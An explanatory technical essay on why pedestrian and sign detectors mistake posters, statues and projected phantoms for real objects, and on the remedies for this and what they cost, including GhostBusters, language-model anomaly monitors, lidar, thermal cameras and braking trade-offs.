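In one simple experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

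At least three rules fit the training images. A classifier could use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller. A test set from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answers there. Similarly, for pedestrians, the rules "a living person is present" and "something with a human outline and clothes is present" give the same answer on every image that contains no likeness of a person.

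Geirhos and colleagues trace the problem partly to how classifiers learn. Training rewards any feature that is sufficient to separate the categories and doesn't require the model to represent everything that makes up an object. They also argue that larger data sets alone don't remove shortcuts, because they contain the same regularities. A million more street images would contain more posters, but in about the same proportion, so $p^{*}$ would stay at 0.98.

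A network's design also affects what it can learn. A convolutional network couldn't have learned the positions of the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters to every part of the image. No equally simple design choice is known to stop a network from using human outlines, and a detector needs those outlines to find people.

Depiction confusion may not always be a shortcut. Calling it one assumes that the model was meant to learn a different rule, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people decide what the intended rule is. Under ImageNet's label rule, a model that labels a plush dog "dog" has learned what it was supposed to learn. But a pedestrian detector that detects people pictured on posters is using a shortcut if its annotators left posters unlabelled.

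### Forced choice among fixed labels

A classifier with a fixed list of labels can make the error even if its features perfectly distinguish bronze horses from living ones. Suppose that, in the city square example, the bronze surface lowered all three of the classifier's raw scores by 5, from 6, 3 and 1 to 1, −2 and −4. The confidence in "horse" would still be 0.95, because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Evidence that counts equally against every label on the list therefore doesn't change the confidence.

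Pedestrian detectors are less constrained because they can treat a region as background. This is reasonable for a poster but poor for a statue in the road, which the car must avoid. A single list of labels has to cover both what a thing looks like and whether it is a real instance. Separate outputs would allow a region to be marked as both "person" and "depiction", as the "IsDepiction" field in Open Images allows for labels.

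A forced choice can't fully explain braking at posters when the detector has a background option. Either the detector's features don't distinguish posters from people, or its training didn't connect that difference to the right answer.

### What would refute the feature-matching explanation

Nassi and colleagues attribute their phantom trial results to feature matching and to the lack of labelled phantoms in training. Having no labelled phantoms corresponds to $d = 0$ in the formula, so a model that relied entirely on features that phantoms share with real objects would have a best confidence of 1 for phantoms too.

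However, the formula doesn't show that such a model must accept phantoms. With no phantoms in training, the loss is the same whether the model would accept or reject them, so the outcome depends on which features it learns. If a detector that had never trained on labelled phantoms reliably rejected them while still finding real people, that would show that the absence of labelled phantoms from training isn't enough to cause the error.

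Retraining would test the claim more directly. Researchers could train the same detector twice, once with labelled phantoms and once with an equal number of ordinary street images, and test both versions on new surfaces and figures. If the first version made as many errors as the second, despite having enough phantoms to learn from, missing examples would not be the main cause. Nobody outside Tesla can run this test on the detector in the Model X because its training data are private.

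Braun and colleagues found that their detector kept making errors on posters, even though it was apparently trained with posters as background. This is some evidence against the idea that missing examples fully explain the confusion, but the detector may have seen too few posters in training to settle the matter.

The claim about feature matching is harder to refute, because every detector computes features of some kind. It becomes testable if it means that a detector uses only the figure's appearance. Researchers could paste the same pedestrian pixels onto a pavement and into a billboard frame, at the same height in the image and with similar clutter around them. If the score dropped sharply inside the frame, the detector would be using the surroundings, and this strict version of the claim would be false.

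## Tests of remedies and their cost in missed people

A remedy for depiction confusion is useful only if the system still finds nearly all real people, since a detector that never reported a person would also never mistake a poster for one. Researchers have tried retraining the detector, checking its output with a second model, and adding evidence from other sensors or earlier moments. Some of the best-documented tests didn't use depictions of people, so their results only partly apply here.

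### Retraining on false detections

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on its own mistakes, labelled as background. Kozlov and Osokin (2018), in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, did this at Intel with a small detector for driver assistance. They collected street images that contained poles and tree trunks, which are typical false detections for such a system, but none of the objects it was meant to detect. They then ran the trained detector on these images and kept those with a detection above 0.3 confidence. Every detection in these images was false, so nobody had to label them.

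Further training on these images reduced the false detections but lowered overall accuracy. Kozlov and Osokin suspect that the network was learning to filter out poles rather than to detect pedestrians well. They halved the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the network, and tried again. The share of missed objects fell from 24% to 14%, with the cut-off set to allow one false box per ten images.

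Average precision did not change. Kozlov and Osokin conclude that the training only made the detector less confident in its strong false detections and didn't eliminate them. For example, if a pole's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a system with a cut-off at 0.5 still reports a pedestrian.

Mistaking posters for people would probably be harder to correct than mistaking poles for people. A pole shares few features with a person, but a poster of a person shares many, so lowering the scores of posters may also lower those of real people. If the extra images contain no people and every poster in them hangs in an empty street, the network can also learn to associate empty streets with the absence of people, and then miss someone walking alone at night.

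Giving depictions their own class might reduce the first problem, because the network would learn to classify posters instead of only suppressing them. Braun and colleagues suggested this for EuroCity Persons but tested it only with riders, where the gain was small. Even a perfect class for depictions would leave many other errors, because 40% to 60% of the false positives in their analysis, depending on the cut-off, were badly placed or repeated boxes that touched a real person or an ignore region.

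In *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a newer method that filters out false detections both in training and in use. During training, an added small classifier rechecks the boxes the detector would learn from as background and removes those that contain much of a person. In use, the same classifier can discard candidate boxes that don't look like people. A further step cuts each box down the middle and keeps it only if both halves also score as a person.

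With all three steps, the miss rate of Faster R-CNN on CityPersons fell by 1.9 percentage points. The miss rate of MetroNext, a much smaller detector, fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points on three benchmarks. On a cheap embedded computer, the steps increased MetroNext's processing time from 377 to 541 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres in the additional 164 milliseconds.

No part of the method specifically targets depictions. Each half of a life-size poster of a person looks like half a person, and the extra classifier receives only the contents of the box, so it can't use the poster's frame or the wall around it. An improvement on posters wouldn't show up in the CityPersons score, which leaves them out. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street data sets, also notes this omission. Guo and colleagues also tested the method on 1,503 images from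 metro cameras in Shenyang, where the miss rate fell by about 2.3 points. Metro stations usually have many advertisements, so it would have been informative to count the boxes on them separately.

### GhostBusters

GhostBusters leaves the detector unchanged and checks each road sign that it reports. Nassi and colleagues developed it after their trials with projected phantoms, and it uses only camera images. Four small networks each receive a different part of the evidence:

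- The light network gets the brightness of the sign, because a projection at night is usually brighter than a real sign.
- The surface network gets the sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The context network gets the surroundings with the sign itself masked out. It learned from road images in which the masked area had either contained a sign or not.
- The depth network gets the apparent movement of the scene between video frames, in which nearer things shift more.

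A fifth network combines their internal representations and classifies the sign as real or fake. The researchers also considered size, viewing angle and focus as cues but didn't build networks for them. They chose a committee over a single network, which might rely almost entirely on brightness and fail when brightness was misleading.

The test used real signs recorded on city streets at night and signs projected on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, the committee caught 99.4% of the projected signs at a threshold where it rejected no real ones. A single ordinary network trained for the same task caught 97.6% at the equivalent threshold, so the committee missed a quarter as many. The committee took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is fast enough for use in a car.

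Nassi and colleagues also report that the committee cut the success rate of phantom attacks on seven sign detectors to 0.01%, from between 81.2% and 99.7% without it. The 0.01% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 0.6% of phantoms pass the committee and the detectors accept at least 81% of phantoms, about 0.5% should get through. Elsewhere they describe the remaining success rate as below 1% on average, which fits better. The 0.01% may come from a different threshold.

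The four networks disagreed on 90% of the samples. Since each could output only "real" or "fake", at least one of them was wrong on every one of those samples. The combined result was accurate because the fifth network had learned which of the four to rely on for these nine surfaces at night. What it learned may not apply to a new surface or in daylight. If images of the same surface appeared in both training and testing, the test would overstate how well the combined system works elsewhere. Training without one surface and then testing on it would give a better estimate.

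When Braun and colleagues trained detectors on equal amounts of data and tested them at night, the one trained on daytime images had a miss rate of 33.4%, compared with 18.6% for the one trained on nighttime images. GhostBusters would probably need daytime examples too, because printed posters and statues are visible during the day, even though sunlight washes out projected images.

### Which cues would work on a statue

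The committee was trained and tested on road signs. The table lists what the same four cues could contribute for other depictions if networks were trained for them.

| Depiction | Light | Surface | Context | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign projected on bricks at night | Too bright | Bricks show through | Often an unlikely place | No help, because real signs are flat too |
| Stop sign printed on a billboard | No help by day | Little help | Billboard frame, no junction | No help, for the same reason |
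| Life-size person on a bus | No help by day | Little help | Side of a bus | Flat |
| Bronze statue | No help by day | Metal instead of skin and cloth | Perhaps a plinth | No help |
| Clothed mannequin on a pavement | No help by day | Only the face and hands | No help | No help |

A statue has real depth and reflects daylight as a person does, so only its surface and context could distinguish it from a person. Even those may not help with a mannequin in a coat, seen from behind. A committee of classifiers works because its members rarely all fail on the same image, but they would all fail on a mannequin.

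The cues could also lead the system to reject real people. A road worker's reflective vest shines in the headlights at night and may look too bright to be real. Relying on context is even riskier. Road signs belong in only a few places, so a network can learn to reject one in the middle of a lane. Pedestrians are seldom in the middle of a lane either, but that is where the car most needs to brake for them, and a context network that rejected people in unusual places would miss them there.

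Real signs could also carry radio transmitters that identify them to vehicles. Nassi and colleagues expect communication between vehicles and their surroundings to limit the opportunities for phantom attacks but not end them. Radio couldn't distinguish real pedestrians from depictions unless everyone carried a transmitter.

### Language models as monitors

For the billboard stop sign, context is the only cue that helps much, and general models have learned a lot about where things belong. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor built on this idea. In a driving simulator, an object detector described the scene in phrases such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard". A language model then checked the description for anything that might make the car behave unsafely.

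The monitor flagged 15 of 16 billboards that showed a stop sign. It also raised false alarms on 9% of observations during normal drives past real stop signs and on 46% during normal drives past traffic lights. At two observations per second, that is about one false alarm every six seconds near stop signs and nearly one per second near traffic lights.

The scoring also favoured the monitor. One alarm at any moment while the billboard was in view counted as a success. If the billboard was in view for five seconds, a monitor that raised alarms at random for 9% of observations would have flagged it with a probability of

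$$1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 0.61$$

When the researchers replaced the detector's descriptions with correct ones from the simulator, the monitor flagged all 16 billboards, and false alarms fell to 3% near stop signs and 15% near traffic lights. The detector's descriptions therefore caused most of the errors. In one case, the detector described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. If the monitor could cancel the car's response to the sign, the car would drive through that junction.

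*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulated scenes but scored every frame separately, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It tested GPT-4o, which received the images directly, and two methods that compare embeddings of each new image with embeddings of normal drives.

| Method | Billboard frames flagged | Normal frames flagged |
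|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 3% |
| Embeddings of image patches | 4% | 41% |
| Embeddings of whole objects, with small regions filtered out | 17% | 11% |

The patch method did worse than chance. Ronecker and colleagues explain that it responds to visual novelty, and neither billboards nor stop signs are novel. It did better on elephants and robots in the road, which are absent from normal drives. Any method that searches for the unfamiliar is poorly suited to depictions, because they are made to resemble familiar things.

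The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was four times as likely to flag a frame with the billboard as one without it. A flag is therefore useful evidence of a billboard, but far too weak to base a braking decision on. Newer models may do much better, and the simulated images may have been harder for GPT-4o than real ones.

Speed is another obstacle. Ronecker and colleagues mention that large models can take several seconds to respond, and a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a fast check with embeddings that runs a slower language model only after an alarm. This saves time on ordinary scenes, but the slower model can't help with a billboard that the fast check fails to flag.

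### Distance and heat

PointVLA's trial with the photograph of detergent suggests that measuring distance can expose a flat depiction regardless of what the detector learned in training. On a road, the usefulness of this check depends on how far away the measurement still works.

Suppose a lidar measures a point every 0.2 degrees. At 40 metres the points are 14 centimetres apart, so three or four fall across a person half a metre wide. That may be enough to show that the body is rounded, at more than twice the distance at which the stereo cameras in the earlier calculation could do so. At 100 metres the points are 35 centimetres apart and only one or two fall across the person, too few to distinguish a rounded body from a flat board. A system that rejected figures for looking flat would risk rejecting distant people, so it should not conclude that a figure is a picture when it has too few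 points to judge the shape.

Lidar helps little when the real object is also flat, as with the stop sign on a T-shirt that stopped Waymo's robotaxis, or when the depiction is a statue. Guo and colleagues add that combining sensors raises costs, because the system needs extra hardware and processing to align the data.

A thermal camera measures emitted heat instead of reflected light. A printed person is roughly the same temperature as the paper, so the figure should largely disappear in a thermal image, as should a statue or a mannequin in the shade. Heat is therefore one of the few cues that can work on both flat and solid depictions. But on a hot day the surroundings can be as warm as skin, and thick winter clothing hides most of a person's heat. In either case, a filter that required a warm figure would reject real people.

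Data sets with thermal images were mostly built to help detectors find people rather than to reject likenesses. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* describes LLVIP, which provides visible and infrared images but labels every human figure with the single class "person". Most people in its images appear at medium size, so it is also less suitable for testing detection at a distance. A test on likenesses would need thermal images of posters, statues and mannequins in different weather.

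### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's driver-assistance software relies entirely on cameras, and there are good arguments for this design even where depictions are concerned. Only a camera can read a stop sign, so adding lidar doesn't remove the need for good image recognition. An extra sensor also helps only if the car combines its data well with the camera's. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian did so even though it had radar.

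Camera images also contain much of the necessary information. GhostBusters separated projected signs from real ones without any other sensor, and a Cybertruck using only cameras stopped for a painted wall. A camera is arguably more useful than lidar for identifying a bronze statue because it records the metal surface and the plinth.

A camera system has to learn its depth cues from examples and may fail on pictures unlike them, whereas a lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is painted on it. Cameras alone may be enough if a company collects the right examples and tests the result, but the GhostBusters figures and a handful of filmed runs at a wall are weak evidence that this is true of any current car. It is hard to find public, independent figures on how often cars with and without lidar brake for the same depictions.

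### Tracking and maps

Many checks over time look for inconsistent detections. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of runtime monitors, describes one that raises an alarm when an object flickers in and out of successive frames. Another learns the usual sizes of detection boxes at different places in the image, and a third turns rules from the highway code into logical checks. In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues combined inconsistencies over time with inconsistencies between two cameras and found detector errors with an average precision of 0.94 on real driving video.

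A poster doesn't cause most of these inconsistencies, because it stays in place from frame to frame and a detector that reports it in the left camera will probably report it in the right one too. Checks on size or position could catch a doll or a van high above the road, but a life-size figure beside the road would pass. Tracking can make the confusion last longer. Kozlov and Osokin used a simple tracker that keeps a weak detection if it overlaps one in the previous frame. This prevents the detector from briefly losing pedestrians, but it would also keep a poster whose score had briefly dropped below the cut-off.

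Stillness is a more useful cue, but a passing car has only seconds to observe it. A map can extend the observation to weeks. If cars from the same fleet have passed a square 200 times and always detected a person at exactly the same spot, the figure is almost certainly a statue. A map can also show that there is no junction near a billboard that shows a stop sign.

Maps of fixed depictions, such as statues, don't help with a picture on a bus or a mannequin that a shop put out that morning. They can also cause a car to miss people, because a car that ignored every detection at a statue's location would also ignore somebody leaning against the statue. A safer design would compare the new image with earlier ones and ignore only what hasn't changed. That requires precise positioning and would have to work in snow, after dark, and when someone has put a scarf on the statue.

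### How many people a filter rejects

A checker like GhostBusters lets some depictions through and rejects some real objects. An earlier version with three networks and no depth check reportedly caught 97.6% of phantoms and rejected 2% of real objects. Suppose a filter for people had the same error rates, and a detector reported 10,000 human figures, of which 9,900 were people and 100 were depictions.

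| | Figures | Rejected by the filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Depictions | 100 | about 98 | about 2 |

The filter removes nearly all the depictions, but two-thirds of the 296 figures it rejects are people. A car that brakes whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.1%, as in the earlier example, would still have to brake for a rejected figure, so the filter would not change the car's behavior.

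The direction that Cohen and colleagues found in CLIP's embeddings would make a worse filter because it misclassified about 12% of images. If it misclassified real people at the same rate, it would reject nearly 1,200 of the 9,900.

To find an acceptable error rate, let $r$ be the number of real people and $d$ the number of depictions. The filter rejects a share $f$ of the people and a share $t$ of the depictions. Let $M$ be the average cost of rejecting a real person and $B$ the cost of braking for nothing. The filter does more good than harm when

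$$r f M < d\,t\,B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f < t \cdot \frac{d}{r} \cdot \frac{B}{M}$$

With 99 people per depiction, $t = 0.976$ and $M$ equal to 1,000 times $B$, the filter may reject at most about one person in 100,000. The 2% in the example is about 2,000 times that limit.

The calculation assumes that the car hits every person the filter rejects, but a driver or a separate obstacle sensor may still prevent the collision. If that happens 99 times out of 100, the average harm from a rejection falls to a hundredth of the assumed value, and the filter can acceptably reject up to one person in 1,000. A rejection rate of 2% would still be 20 times that limit.

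Errors in single images also matter less if the filter checks a figure repeatedly. Suppose the car ignores a figure only after the filter has rejected it in ten frames in a row. If the errors were independent, a filter with a 2% error rate would practically never reject a real person ten times in a row, and it would still catch about 78% of the depictions, since $0.976^{10} \approx 0.78$. But the errors are probably far from independent. A worker's vest that looks too bright in one frame will look too bright in the next, so repetition may help least with the people the filter is most likely to reject.

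### What needless braking costs

Designers may accept needless stops because missing a pedestrian is usually far worse, but repeated stops are still a nuisance. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Phantom Braking & Pedestrian Safety Concerns Continue* cites 758 complaints that American regulators received in 2022 about Teslas slowing down for no reason. The complaints cover all causes, so the total doesn't indicate how many of these cars reacted to depictions.

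On a fast road a needless stop can cause a crash, as it did for the Li Auto. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, one second apart. The first brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the first car is slower by

$$a\,t_r = 8 \times 1.5 = 12 \text{ metres per second}$$

This difference remains while both cars brake. The 28-metre gap is too short, so the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 43 km/h. The second driver would have needed a gap of at least $27.8 \times 1.5 \approx 42$ metres.

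Gentler braking avoids most of this danger. If the first car slows at 3 metres per second squared and the second driver brakes hard after the same 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by only about 5 metres. A car could therefore slow gently while it gathers more evidence about a doubtful figure, and brake hard only if the figure still seems real.

The delay is dangerous when the figure is a real person. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard at once needs 12 metres to stop. If it slows gently for half a second first, it needs 16 metres, and it would hit a person 14 metres ahead at about 21 km/h. Gentle braking is therefore better suited to figures that are still far away.

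The ratio of people to depictions also differs between roads. Few people walk along an expressway, so most human figures there may be on billboards. Suppose that 90 out of 100 figures are depictions, that one needless hard stop in 20 causes a rear-end crash, and that such a crash is on average a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Then $B/M$ is $1/20 \times 1/10$, or 1/200.

| Road | People per depiction | $B/M$ | Highest acceptable rejection rate |
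|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 99 | 1/1,000 | 0.001% |
| City street where other safeguards prevent 99% of collisions | 99 | 1/10 | 0.1% |
| Expressway | 1/9 | 1/200 | 4.4% |

On these invented numbers, a filter that rejects 2% of real people would be worth using on the expressway but dangerous in the city. The filter could reasonably be allowed to reject more detections on the expressway than in the city, but the car would have to identify the type of road reliably and detect when an accident or a breakdown has put people on the expressway.

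### What a developer would have to measure

The most important measurement is the share of real people that the filter rejects. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, showing that a filter rejects fewer than one person in 100,000 would require testing it on about 300,000 people without a single rejection. That is nearly three times the number of pedestrians in the daytime training images of EuroCity Persons. The test would also need different people in different places, because a thousand frames of one pedestrian provide little more evidence than a single frame.

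GhostBusters rejected no real signs in its test, but a true rejection rate of 0.06% would be compatible with that result even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs. This rate is about 60 times the limit for a city street. If the committee had the same error rates with people, it would reject about six of the 9,900 people along with 99 of the 100 depictions, so a rejected figure would have more than a 5% chance of being a person.

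A filter that rejects one real pedestrian in 100,000 overall might reject one in 100 of those who stand still in reflective clothing, sit in a wheelchair or wear a costume, so the developer would need separate counts for such groups, and for darkness, rain and long distances. The rejection rate for depictions needs a similar breakdown, because success with projected signs is no evidence of success with mannequins.

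The filter can run on recorded drives, or in cars on the road where it has no control over the brakes, while people check the figures it would have rejected. This gives an error rate on ordinary streets without putting anyone at risk. It also shows how often depictions appear and how often the car would have braked for them. Judging whether the filter is worth having requires both numbers.

A braking test with dummies can't show whether a depiction filter would make a car miss real people. A car with a good filter could hit a dummy either because the filter had failed to recognise a child or because it had correctly recognised a dummy. CleanTechnica describes a demonstration in which a Tesla struck a child-sized cardboard cut-out in all eight runs. The organiser, a long-standing critic of Tesla, runs a company that sells competing software. Some viewers suggested that a human driver couldn't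 have stopped in time either. Others suggested that the car might have been able to tell a dummy from a real child, but this is unlikely because the car did brake, though too late.
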